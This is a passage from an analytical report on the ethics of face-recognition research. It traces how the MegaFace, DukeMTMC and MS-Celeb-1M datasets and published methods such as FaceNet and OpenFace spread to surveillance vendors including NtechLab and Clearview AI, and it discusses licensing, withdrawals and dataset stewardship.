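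Tencent (83.29%), IntelliVision (over 93%) and the Chinese search company Sogou also publicised their results, and Biometric Update carried their announcements. The results served as credentials, which were most valuable to companies that few customers had heard of.

In early 2016 NtechLab released FindFace, an app that let anyone photograph a stranger and search for the person's profile on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. People used it to identify subway passengers and to expose actors in pornography. Newspapers outside Russia reported on the app that spring, before the University of Washington praised NtechLab's result in a press release and before the training set came out. The company later closed the public app and concentrated on business and government customers, including the city of Moscow.

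The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the Moscow system in July 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, and held that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. In August 2019 Glukhin had ridden the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, but the European Court accepted that they had probably used it both to identify him and to find him.

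Police arrested the right man, so this case differs from the errors that NIST measures. A more accurate system would have made his arrest easier. A benchmark organiser who counts only false matches as harm will assume that every improvement in accuracy makes face recognition safer.

Later that month the EU sanctioned NtechLab. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) lists the company for giving "technical or material support" to serious human rights violations. It describes how Moscow police used face recognition to detain journalists, opposition activists and men avoiding mobilisation for the war in Ukraine. The EU also listed the police, the city's technology department, a second vendor called Tevian and the city-founded company that had organised the software tenders, each for its own role. The regulation's case against NtechLab is based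 on its work for the city, not on the source of its training photographs.

No public evidence shows that MegaFace photographs were used to train the Moscow system. NtechLab trained its winning 2015 model on 18.4 million private photographs, before the university's training set existed. A company spokesman told Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of the New York Times, for *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019), that NtechLab had deleted MegaFace after the contest and had never trained "the main build" of its algorithm on it. His statement does not cover other builds, and outsiders cannot check it. NtechLab almost certainly used some academic data, since the training set for its small model had exactly as many photographs and people as CASIA-WebFace, a public research set. But the documented benefit NtechLab got from MegaFace is the reputation it gained by winning.

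The expansion continued despite the ruling and the sanctions. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credited the city's system with identifying more than 30,000 offenders, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. Judging whether the system is fair would also require a count of the people police stopped by mistake or correctly identified for holding up a placard. In September CNews' *Нейросеть NtechLab сделает улицы и парки Республики Тыва безопаснее* (2026) announced NtechLab software for streets and parks in Tuva, a republic in southern Siberia. The following month Gerden's *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life* (2026) described plans covering transport, shops and public services. In late November Vladimir Putin said that face recognition had helped reduce crime in Moscow, according to Москва 24's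 *Путин отметил, что система распознавания лиц в Москве помогла снизить преступность* (2026).

### What the Flickr users had agreed to

The organisers wanted a public dataset "free of licensing restrictions". But when Adam Harvey, an artist who investigates face datasets, checked the licences of all 3,311,471 photographs in the training set, he found that 69% prohibited commercial use (*MegaFace Dataset*, 2021). Every licence required credit to the photographer, which the dataset did not provide.

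Nick Alt, an entrepreneur whose pictures of children at a public event ended up in MegaFace, told Hill and Krolik that he had chosen Flickr because he could forbid commercial use. He said he would never have agreed to the pictures being used for machine learning. It is unclear whether a company breaks such a licence by testing an algorithm in a university contest, because the research may formally be non-commercial even if the company then advertises its score.

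A Creative Commons licence gives the photographer's permission, not that of the person in the picture, so stricter enforcement would not have solved the main problem. One boy was in the dataset because his uncle had posted photographs of a family reunion. Ryan Merkley, then the chief executive of Creative Commons, warned in March 2019 against conflating copyright with privacy. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) cites his statement in discussing MegaFace. The organisers relied on the licences as authority to distribute faces, though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

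Yahoo had protected users by distributing links instead of pictures, so that a photograph would disappear from the collection if its owner deleted it or made it private. The Washington team removed this protection by distributing copies of the pictures. MegaFace contained no names, but it included a number identifying each Flickr account, and Hill and Krolik used these numbers to trace photographers and families. A university spokesman said the researchers had kept the numbers to honour the licences.

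### Who downloaded the faces

Researchers had to accept the University of Washington's terms to get the dataset. The terms allowed use only for "non-commercial research and educational purposes" and, if a researcher worked for a company, also bound the employer. Researchers accepted full responsibility for using the data and promised to defend the university against any resulting claims. The university did not guarantee that the pictures were free of copyright problems, and it could end anyone's access at any time.

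Hill obtained the university's download records through a public-records request. They list thousands of downloads, including by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii. Harvey found requests in the same records from Europol, the Turkish police, a Danish police unit and the camera maker Hikvision. Another came from Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces copied from the web. A request does not show how the requester used the photographs. A police laboratory, for example, may have wanted only to test a product before buying it.

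The records show that the university knew enough to question applicants, since it collected their names and organisations. It had also reserved the power to refuse or withdraw access, yet when the New York Times requested the dataset in 2019, approval took less than a minute. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (Hanley et al., 2020) uses MegaFace as an example of research-only terms that a dataset's creators cannot readily enforce once companies have the data. That is a reason to check applicants before releasing the data, when it is still easy to refuse them.

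The two MegaFace papers do not discuss how anyone might misuse the photographs or the improved software. The first mentions privacy once, to explain why companies could not share their own collections. In 2015 the organisers could not have predicted Glukhin's arrest, but they had named police searches as an application. By the time they released the training set, FindFace was already an example of what a winning entrant might sell. By Thompson's standard, the organisers can fairly plead ignorance for the first contest, but that excuse is weak for the second dataset.

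Samsung, Google, Intel and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, and Google also competed. SenseTime, a Chinese company whose technology has been used to monitor Uyghurs, told Hill and Krolik that its researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. The university told Hill and Krolik that all uses of the photographs in its researchers' database were lawful, and that an Illinois law requiring consent for face scans applies to private entities, not public universities. If that is right, the legal risk fell on the companies that had accepted the university's terms.

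In June 2020 the university stopped distributing MegaFace, saying that the contest had ended and that maintaining the platform was too burdensome. Neither reason implied that there was anything wrong with using existing copies. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, still uses MegaFace under the research-only terms. To avoid redistributing pictures, it releases only lists of file names and directs readers to the original providers for the images, although the University of Washington had closed its download service six years earlier.

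## DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M: two withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

A year before the University of Washington closed MegaFace, Duke University and Microsoft each took a popular dataset offline. Duke's DukeMTMC contains videos of people walking across campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contains about 10 million photographs of faces from the web. Both withdrawals followed an investigation by Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace, which the Financial Times reported in April 2019. Researchers went on using both datasets, mostly through copies other people had made.

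### Eight cameras at Duke

One day in March 2014, computer scientists at Duke filmed the campus in Durham, North Carolina, with eight fixed cameras. They chose the periods between lectures, when the paths were busiest, and kept 85 minutes of high-definition video from each camera. Five people then spent a year marking each pedestrian's position and matching people across the videos. *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) reports 2,834 people, more than in all earlier datasets of this kind combined, but the annotation file covers only 1,812 of them.

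DukeMTMC is a dataset for testing software that tracks people through a network of cameras. A tracker gives each person a number and is meant to keep the same number when the person leaves one camera's view and enters another's. Most of the camera views at Duke did not overlap, and at times 50 people were crossing the gaps between them.

Ristani and colleagues also proposed a new way to score trackers, which they explained with the example of a suspect at an airport. One tracker makes a single mistake at the security checkpoint and loses the man for the last third of his route. Another switches his ID number seven times but is right 83% of the time, which is enough for officers to arrest him at the gate. The second tracker scores higher on the new measure, which counts how long a tracker is right, whereas older measures counted the switches and ranked the first higher. By the new measure,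 the Duke team's own tracker was far from a usable product, since it identified people correctly for only about 36% of the time they were in view.

The researchers designed the score with a police use in mind. They named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications, and the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work. The limitations they listed were the single outdoor scene, the soft light of an overcast day and the lack of overlapping views. All three concern the quality of the test rather than the people filmed or the people better trackers would follow.

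### Recognising someone without a face

Most later users wanted the footage for *person re-identification*, which means finding a pedestrian pictured by one camera in pictures from other cameras. Zheng, Zheng and Yang (2017) used a version of the dataset for this task, DukeMTMC-reID, in *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro*. They cropped pedestrians from the videos every two seconds (120 frames), using outlines that came with the footage, and got 36,411 pictures. Their paper was mainly about a way to train networks with artificial images, and the Duke pictures were one of several tests for it.

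Like face recognition, the software compares embeddings, but each picture shows the whole figure, so the network can use clothing, build and bags as well as the face. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that the pictures come from one campus over a short period when people hardly changed their clothes. A system that relies on clothing may recognise someone ten minutes later but not the next day.

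Re-identification is still useful for surveillance because it can link views of a person in which face recognition is of little help. Security cameras often record the back of a head, or a face only a few pixels wide. If one camera on the route gets a clear picture of the face, an operator can identify the person along the whole route, even though most of the tracking did not use face recognition.

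Face recognition researchers also used the footage. Harvey and LaPlace's web page *Duke MTMC Dataset* traces pictures of the students to QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising low-resolution faces. SeeQuestor, a company that supplies police forces, paid for part of that dataset.

### What the review board had approved

Duke's institutional review board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that researchers could get only on request, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The board investigated after the press reports, and the website came down on 25 April 2019.

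Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, apologised that June in a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). He wrote that he had believed he was following the board's guidelines. The team had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody had asked. He accepted "full responsibility" and said the board was not to blame, because he had failed to consult it at critical points.

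This admission is unusually clear for a field in which so many people can point to someone else. Tomasi said what he had done wrong and did not blame his students, his funders or the companies that downloaded the data. But the faults he admitted were departures from the protocol, and he was defensive about the purpose of the research. He wrote that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in determining anyone's identity. This is true in the sense that his trackers assigned numbers, not names, but it is less convincing as a description of the work's purpose, given the airport arrest in his own team's paper. Harvey and LaPlace also found a 2017 follow-up by the dataset's creators on analysing crowds and social gatherings "for surveillance and security applications".

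Following the protocol would have helped somewhat. If researchers had needed to ask for the data, Duke would have known who had it and could have refused some requests. Without that record, a university vice president told the Duke Chronicle that Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used it. But an application process limits access only if someone is willing to refuse applicants, and the University of Washington approved applications for MegaFace within a minute. The review board was also not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of better tracking. An indoor study with controlled access could have protected the students and still helped to build the same surveillance tools.

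### Who used the footage

Harvey and LaPlace identified a dataset's users by collecting papers that cited it, checking whether the work would have required downloading it, and recording where the researchers worked. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”*, explains that they left out papers that only mention a dataset or that use a model someone else had trained on it. Their counts therefore miss indirect use and any company that publishes nothing.

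Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 citations of DukeMTMC from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included SenseTime, Hikvision, Megvii and CloudWalk, which the New York Times had named among the companies supplying face recognition to police tracking the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Researchers at two Chinese military institutions, the National University of Defense Technology and the People's Liberation Army's Army Engineering University, had also tested software on the footage. Microsoft had done the same, and the US Department of Homeland Security had supported or carried out work with it. Harvey and LaPlace observe that the Chinese companies technically had the same reasons for using the data as the American and European users.

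A paper proves that a company's researchers had the pictures and used them in an experiment, but not that the company's products contain anything learned from Duke students. Peng and colleagues, in their study of dataset use, found no clear evidence of commercial use. The papers are more damaging as evidence of what Duke could have known. Researchers on more than 90 projects in China publicly acknowledged using the dataset in 2018 alone, so its creators could have found several surveillance companies by searching for papers that cited their work. By Thompson's standard, they could plead ignorance of the particular users in 2016, but not by 2018.

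### Microsoft's million names

Microsoft Research published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. Most face recognition research tested whether two pictures matched, but in *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wanted a program to name the person in a picture and link the name to an entry in Freebase, a public database of facts. For example, it should link a picture of Anne Hathaway to the entry for the actress, not the one for Shakespeare's wife. The applications they mention include image search, captions and the analysis of news video.

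To build MS-Celeb-1M, Guo and colleagues ranked the people in Freebase by how often they appeared on the web and kept the top million. They released about 10 million photographs of the first 100,000. For the other 900,000 they released only the names, as a target list for researchers who wanted to collect more pictures. One aim was to narrow the gap with companies such as Google, whose private collection had 100 to 200 million images. Guo and colleagues chose celebrities partly because the pictures would be easier to redistribute. They wrote that security agencies may hold many labelled faces for identifying criminals but cannot share them.

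The team used the word "celebrity" loosely. By its own figures, more than 90% of the million people appeared in fewer than 30 documents on the web. Harvey and LaPlace's *Microsoft Celeb* reports that the photographs included 69,219 pictures of 798 journalists, as well as 220 of the artist Ai Weiwei and 104 of Laura Poitras, who made a documentary about Edward Snowden. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Julie Brill, a former US privacy regulator, were on the target list, but the dataset had no pictures of them.

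Having a name on Microsoft's list could be enough for others to collect a person's photos. Researchers at a laboratory that SenseTime ran jointly with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the names as search terms and gathered about 7 million more images of 285,000 people. Microsoft had supplied the names but never distributed those images.

Nobody had asked the people in the dataset for consent. The technology writer Adam Greenfield, who was among them, told the Financial Times he was "in no sense a public person". The newspaper's report, which ran in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, lists IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii among the commercial users.

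Microsoft removed the dataset soon after the newspaper's first report. It said that the site was for academic purposes, that a former employee had run it, and that it was taken down "because the research challenge is over". The claim about academic purposes matches the stated terms. The claim about the former employee is weak, because five Microsoft researchers had published the dataset under the company's name and Microsoft Research had organised a competition with it in 2017. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected that the company's lawyers were worried about European data protection law, which restricts the processing of biometric data. Microsoft said it was not aware of any such problem.

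The official explanation, that the challenge had ended, also gave no one else a reason to stop using the data, since a challenge can end without anything being wrong with its data. In November 2019 a paper with an author from Microsoft Research used MS-Celeb-1M to train software that analyses facial movements, and the project released a smaller version of the dataset. Tomasi had at least admitted a fault, but in a student newspaper rather than in a notice where researchers would look for the data.

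### A count of the papers

Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied the effect of the withdrawals. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they reported an initial count of at least 135 papers that used the Duke data and appeared after the takedown. At least 116 of these papers used a derivative such as DukeMTMC-reID, so closing Duke's website did not cut off their access to the data.

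For the full study in 2021, Peng and colleagues looked for every paper that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild or one of their known derivatives. They drew a sample, and Peng read 946 papers to record which datasets each had actually used. The results for the two withdrawn datasets were:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
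| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Papers in the sample that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so scaling up the 2020 figures gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in the first full year after the withdrawals. These are lower bounds, because the team had no systematic way to find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

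It identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets. Twenty-one made a new application possible, as DukeMTMC-reID did. Seven added labels, such as race, gender or "attractiveness". Five were cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which had many pictures filed under the wrong name. A derivative is much easier to make than a new dataset because its maker needs no cameras, volunteers or review board. As far as the team could tell, software alone could have produced DukeMTMC-reID from Duke's files.

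### How the research-only condition drops out

Both datasets came with terms against commercial use. Duke used a Creative Commons licence that let people share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes. This does not stop a police force or an army, since government use is not commercial. Microsoft's terms were stricter on copying, and one documented derivative shows how they could still lose their effect:

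1. Microsoft releases the photographs in 2016. Its terms allow people to use and modify them for "non-commercial research" and forbid them to distribute the dataset or derivatives.
2. In April 2018 someone posts a cleaned version on GitHub, a site for sharing code. ruochunjin (2018), in *C-MS-Celeb*, describes it as having 6,464,018 images of 94,682 celebrities. The listed licence is GPL-3.0, a free-software licence that permits commercial use.
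3. A developer trains a network on the cleaned photographs and publishes the finished model, again under a licence that permits commercial use.
4. A company downloads the model and puts it in a product. It needs no photographs, and it may never see any licence except the developer's.

The first two steps are on record for C-MS-Celeb. The last two describe the general pattern, not the history of a known product. The restriction nominally disappears at the second step. The repository is 20.1 megabytes, about three bytes per image, so it must hold a list of which pictures to keep and whom they show, not the pictures themselves. Its maker could perhaps license the list, but not Microsoft's photographs. Someone who sees "GPL-3.0" beside a face dataset could easily think the license covers the photographs too.

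The third step matters more because a trained model is a file of numbers, and nobody can readily tell from it whose faces were used in training. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. It is unclear whether those 18 licences break Microsoft's terms, because the terms did not specify how they applied to trained models.

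The team found 14 online discussions in which developers asked whether they could sell a product based on a model trained on research-only data. One reply said that more or less everyone assumes the data licence does not apply to the model, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did. Some of the questions were about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures with a research-only licence. Keras and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building neural networks, include models trained on ImageNet.

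A Keras representative answered that a trained model generally has its own licence and does not inherit the dataset's, then advised the questioner to consult a lawyer. A PyTorch representative, citing the project's legal team, wrote that a model might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but that they had no answer they could publish. Both replies may be legally sound, but they left the decision to the user, who knew less about the training data than the people distributing the model. Peng's team calls this evidence anecdotal, and 14 discussions cannot show how common the practice is among companies.

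The withdrawals made the problem worse in one respect. When Microsoft closed its site, the terms of use disappeared with it, but the photographs remained on file-sharing services. A careful developer in 2020 could therefore have obtained the photographs more easily than the terms for using them. Harvey told the Financial Times that the data had become "completely disassociated" from any rules Microsoft had set.

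### Whether the data still circulate

The Princeton counts cover 2020 and 2021, and some later evidence suggests a decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with Peng's 21. But the searches may not be comparable, because a search for the dataset's original name can miss projects that mention only a cleaned copy, such as MS1MV2.

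Researchers still train on the cleaned copies. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a new way to train face recognition networks, describes MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 as "commonly used" datasets. MS1MV2 has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, most of what Microsoft released ten years earlier. Researchers have published scores for existing methods trained on the same data, so anyone who stops using it loses the easiest way to compare a new method with those.

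The Duke images have stayed in use for similar reasons. *Erasing, Transforming, and Noising Defense Network for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2023) describes three derivatives of them and says one is "for research use only in this work". *Disentangled Representations for Short-Term and Long-Term Person Re-Identification* (2024) tests its method on DukeMTMC-reID. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* found that DukeMTMC was one of the two most widely used datasets in the work it covers. The review mentions that Duke had retracted the data and that some researchers still use it, then compares methods by their scores on it. Specialists, at least, knew about the withdrawal by then, so publicizing it better would probably not have been enough to end the dataset's use.

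### Sharing out the duty of care

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan conclude that no single party can prevent the harm and propose *dataset stewardship*, which means continuing to look after a dataset once it is public. Peng and colleagues divide the work as follows:

- Dataset creators state whether their terms cover trained models, control who gets access, and publish an explicit notice if they withdraw the data.
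- Conference committees make researchers name and justify their datasets and check whether any has been withdrawn.
- Dataset users follow the terms and consider whether the data suit their purpose.
- Other researchers study how people use a dataset over time, before there is a scandal.

They separate blame from responsibility, so someone who did nothing wrong may still have a duty to act if they are well placed to reduce a harm. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual users, warning that taking "no position" on a dataset's ethics is still a position.

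A duty shared among four groups may weigh lightly on each of them. Darley and Latané's listeners were slower to help when they thought others could, and a reviewer who assumes that the dataset's creator has dealt with consent is in a similar position. But the comparison only partly fits the proposal, because the listeners all had the same task, whereas most of the proposed tasks differ and only one party can do some of them. For example, only Microsoft could have officially told people to stop using MS-Celeb-1M. Assigning each task to a named party counters diffusion, provided that someone notices when that party fails to do it.

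That proviso is the proposal's weakest point. The tasks do overlap, because creators, users and committees are all expected to check for withdrawn data, and each could leave the check to the others. The plan also relies on goodwill and does not cover malicious users or harm outside research. Dataset creators told the team that their work already earned little recognition and that extra duties could discourage it further. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) raises the same problem about an independent steward, which would need funding and get little credit in a field that rewards record scores.

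Conferences have the most practical power over researchers. A scientist who gives up DukeMTMC-reID alone loses a comparison that competitors can still report, but a major conference can remove that disadvantage by refusing all papers that use the dataset. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have objected to the dataset, so checking submissions for it is feasible. But a company that doesn't need to publish can ignore a conference's rules, and no conference can recall a model already in a product.

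The creators had more control over the datasets before release than anyone had afterwards. Duke could have kept to the conditions its board had set, and Microsoft could have decided not to distribute the faces. After release, the many parties who handle a dataset can limit its spread, but this is a poor substitute for the creator's decision while it still holds the only copy.

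## Clearview AI: published algorithms, open code and a police product

Duke and Microsoft could take their own copies of a dataset offline, but nobody can withdraw a published method even to that extent, because anyone who has read the paper can write the program again. In 2015 Google researchers published an influential method for recognising faces, and within months Carnegie Mellon University released free software based on it. In 2016 a small New York company now called Clearview AI began building a search engine for strangers' faces, which it later sold to the police.

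### Learning from three photographs

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network that converts a photograph of a face into an embedding of 128 numbers. They scaled every embedding to length one, so the squared distance between two of them ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 4. The network learns from *triplets*: an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of a stranger. For each triplet, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss:

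L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(a) is the embedding of the anchor, and ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² is its squared distance from the other photograph of the same person. The margin α, which the team set at 0.2, is how much greater the stranger's squared distance has to be. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 for the matching photograph and 0.6 for the stranger. The loss is then 0.1, and the program adjusts the network to pull the matching pair together and push the stranger away. If the stranger were at 0.8, the loss would be zero and the triplet would have no effect on the network.

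Most random triplets are that easy, so the team had to search for difficult ones. Always choosing the most similar stranger could make the network give every face the same embedding. The team therefore preferred photographs of strangers that were further away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin, as in the example.

FaceNet scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, up from the previous best of 99.47%. Google trained it on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people, but an imitator could get much of the benefit with fewer. In a test with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million photographs raised the share of matching pairs it recognised from 76.3% to 85.1%. A further tenfold increase added only about one percentage point.

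Schroff and colleagues could also store each embedding in 128 bytes without losing accuracy. At that size, three billion faces take up 384 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### What Google published and what it declined to sell

In 2011, before Google published the method, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that a tool for identifying anyone by face was the only technology the company had built and held back, because people could use it "in a very bad way". Hill writes in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that Facebook had developed a similar tool and also kept it internal. In December 2018 Google's cloud business said it would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* distinguishes between confirming that someone is who they claim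 to be and identifying people in a crowd without their consent, and describes the company as cautious about offering face recognition to others.

That caution did not extend to the research paper, in which Schroff and colleagues described the loss, the layers of the network and how they chose triplets in enough detail for others to rebuild the system. They did not discuss misuse, and their example application was sorting one user's own photographs.

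Google had some reasons to see publication as less risky than a product. It did not release the trained network or the photographs with the paper, and other groups were publishing methods that were almost as accurate. Keeping FaceNet secret would probably have delayed a determined imitator only slightly. Thompson objects that this reasoning would excuse every one of those groups equally. Google's refusal to sell face recognition also bound only Google, and the paper helped companies that had made no such promise.

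### OpenFace and its request to users

In October 2015 Brandon Amos, then at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues released *OpenFace*, a free version of Google's method. In the instructions for an early version, Amos demonstrated it with two photographs each of John Lennon and Eric Clapton. The squared distance between the two pictures of Lennon was 0.31, and between the two of Clapton 0.26, while every pairing of Lennon with Clapton was above 1.05. A programmer could reproduce the comparison with a few lines of code.

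The first model was far less accurate than that of Google, one of the project's funders. It scored 84.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild after training on about 600,000 photographs from two public datasets, and Amos invited anyone with a larger collection to get in touch. Three months later, *OpenFace 0.2.0* (2016) reported 92.9% accuracy and a cut in training time from a week to a day. It offered the code and demonstrations to "developers interested in building face recognition applications".

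The *OpenFace* project page has a section headed "Please use responsibly!", in which Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan wrote that they did not support applications that "violate privacy and security" and that they aimed to help cognitively impaired people understand their surroundings. But they released the code and trained models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software if they pass on the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they change. The licence disclaims liability for damage and does not restrict what the software is used for. A company could therefore ignore the notice and use OpenFace to identify strangers without their consent while still complying with the licence.

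Amos knew that a stricter license was possible, because his instructions recommended a more accurate Oxford model licensed only for non-commercial research. The history of MegaFace and DukeMTMC suggests that such a restriction would have been hard to enforce. Unlike a polite request, though, it would have given a cautious company's lawyers a reason to object. The project page also listed a home surveillance dashboard built with OpenFace among "notable relevant projects". Home surveillance may be harmless, but the listing shows that the team knew other people were using the software for more than assistance.

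### What Clearview took from published research

Hoan Ton-That, a programmer from Australia whose name also appears in the MegaFace download records, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that added Donald Trump's hair to photographs. After moving to New York in 2016, he began reading academic papers on image recognition. He founded Clearview AI with Richard Schwartz, a former aide to Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, and recruited engineers. One was hired to perfect an algorithm "derived from academic papers", according to The New York Times' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020).

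Kashmir Hill, who wrote that report, does not identify the papers in it. In a talk published by UVA Law, she said Ton-That had acknowledged a debt to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and told her, "I was standing on the shoulders of giants." A columnist for Daily Maverick (2023) wrote that the founders began with open-source tools but did not name them. AIM Research's *30 Billion Faces Later Hoan Ton-That Is Out* compares Clearview's network with FaceNet without giving a source. The Illinois lawsuits against Clearview concerned consent for the use of people's faces, so they did not depend on whose algorithm the company had started from.

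This evidence is enough to conclude that Clearview built on published research, and probably on open code, but not that it used FaceNet or OpenFace. The similarity between Clearview's description of its system and Google's method proves little, because many systems used embeddings by then.

Clearview also needed photographs, and an engineer helped write a program to *scrape* them (copy them automatically) from Facebook, YouTube, news sites and other websites. The payment service Venmo was an early target. Hill told EFF that Venmo's home page showed real transactions with users' profile pictures, so Ton-That had a program visit it every few seconds and collected millions of faces. Privacy advocates had complained for years that Venmo made transactions public by default, but they mainly worried about the payments.

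Clearview converts each picture into an embedding and stores similar ones together in groups it calls "neighborhoods". A search finds the right group and returns its photographs, with links to the pages they came from. Those links often lead to a name, although the software only compares faces.

Before the founders turned to police work, an early version of the software was used to screen guests at a party celebrating Trump's election. Hill said in her talk that it was used to turn away at least two anti-fascist activists. The company then described this success in a presentation for the Hungarian government, proposed using the software at the border, and said it was already loaded with people linked to George Soros's pro-democracy foundations. The founders could hardly claim not to know that the software could be misused politically, since they had offered it for that purpose.

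### Free trials for individual officers

Clearview also approached hotels, property companies and billionaires. A security executive at one property company, who had worked for the New York Police Department (NYPD), introduced the founders to former colleagues. The company began offering officers 30-day free trials, often asking only for an email address. Annual licences started at $2,000. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its product in the year to January 2020.

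Officers had good reason to be impressed by Clearview. Indiana State Police solved a shooting within 20 minutes by searching it with a picture of the gunman from a bystander's phone. He had no driving licence or adult arrest record, so a search of government photographs would have missed him, but someone had posted a video of him on social media with his name in the caption. Hill (2021) describes a 2019 case in which a Homeland Security agent was trying to identify a man who appeared in pictures of child abuse. Clearview found him in the background of an Instagram photograph, and the department has subscribed ever since.

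The free trials let individual officers make deployment decisions that their departments would usually make. A department that buys software usually has to consider the cost and may ask its lawyers about privacy. A detective on a free trial could search for anyone, using any photograph, before a superior had heard of the product. Hill told Hendrix that officers in New York passed the product on to colleagues and other agencies while nobody checked whether it worked on surveillance footage.

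Clearview knew more about these searches than most vendors know about their customers' work. When police officers searched for Hill's face at her request, company representatives phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the media. Ton-That said the software had flagged the searches as anomalous. If Clearview can notice a search for one reporter, it can also look for officers who search for their neighbours or former partners.

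Police had little independent information about the company. In January 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had claimed in its advertising to have helped solve a New York case, though the NYPD said it had played no part. Officers were also uploading sensitive photographs to the servers of an untested start-up. The following month, a data breach exposed the company's customer list, according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*.

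NIST did not test Clearview's algorithm until 2021, about three years after police began using it. The algorithm performed well, but Hill reported in *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test* that the test covered only verification, which compares two photographs, whereas police use Clearview for identification, which searches a whole gallery for a match. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of three billion strangers' photographs would produce three false matches on average. A vendor can reduce this risk by showing only the closest faces, but a test on pairs of photographs cannot measure how well that works in a gallery of billions.

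### Whether the advance was ethical or technical

Hill told EFF that Clearview's achievement was "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough". In her book, she calls this "ethical arbitrage" (quoted by Kolbe-Guyot in *Book Review*). Large companies could have built the same product but thought it too dangerous, so a newcomer with fewer scruples had the market to itself.

The technical half of this judgement is largely right. According to Kolbe-Guyot, the book describes two Swiss journalists who built their own face search engine with freely available photographs and software. PimEyes, a website that anyone can use, finds other pictures of a face and charges $30 a month to show where they are. Clearview did substantial engineering to collect and search billions of pictures, and Biometric Update's *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets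 US notice* covers its method for assembling training data from the web. Officers found that it worked on turned heads and people in hats, where their older software had failed. But much of its advantage came from the gallery, as the Indiana case shows. Other companies had avoided building such a gallery mainly for non-technical reasons.

Calling those reasons "ethical" is less exact. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. Hill said in her talk that the company had also discussed glasses that identify people but was "a little bit afraid that it might be illegal". Ton-That, by his own account, was living on credit card debt. He had far less to lose from a lawsuit than Facebook did, so legal risk may partly explain what looks like a difference in scruples.

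Before Clearview, NtechLab's FindFace had already let the Russian public identify strangers, starting in early 2016, though it searched only one social network. Only a few large American companies showed the restraint that Hill describes, and it could protect the public only while nobody else could build such a tool. By publishing methods and code, researchers, including those at Google, made it increasingly likely that others could.

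### Letters, lawsuits and the First Amendment

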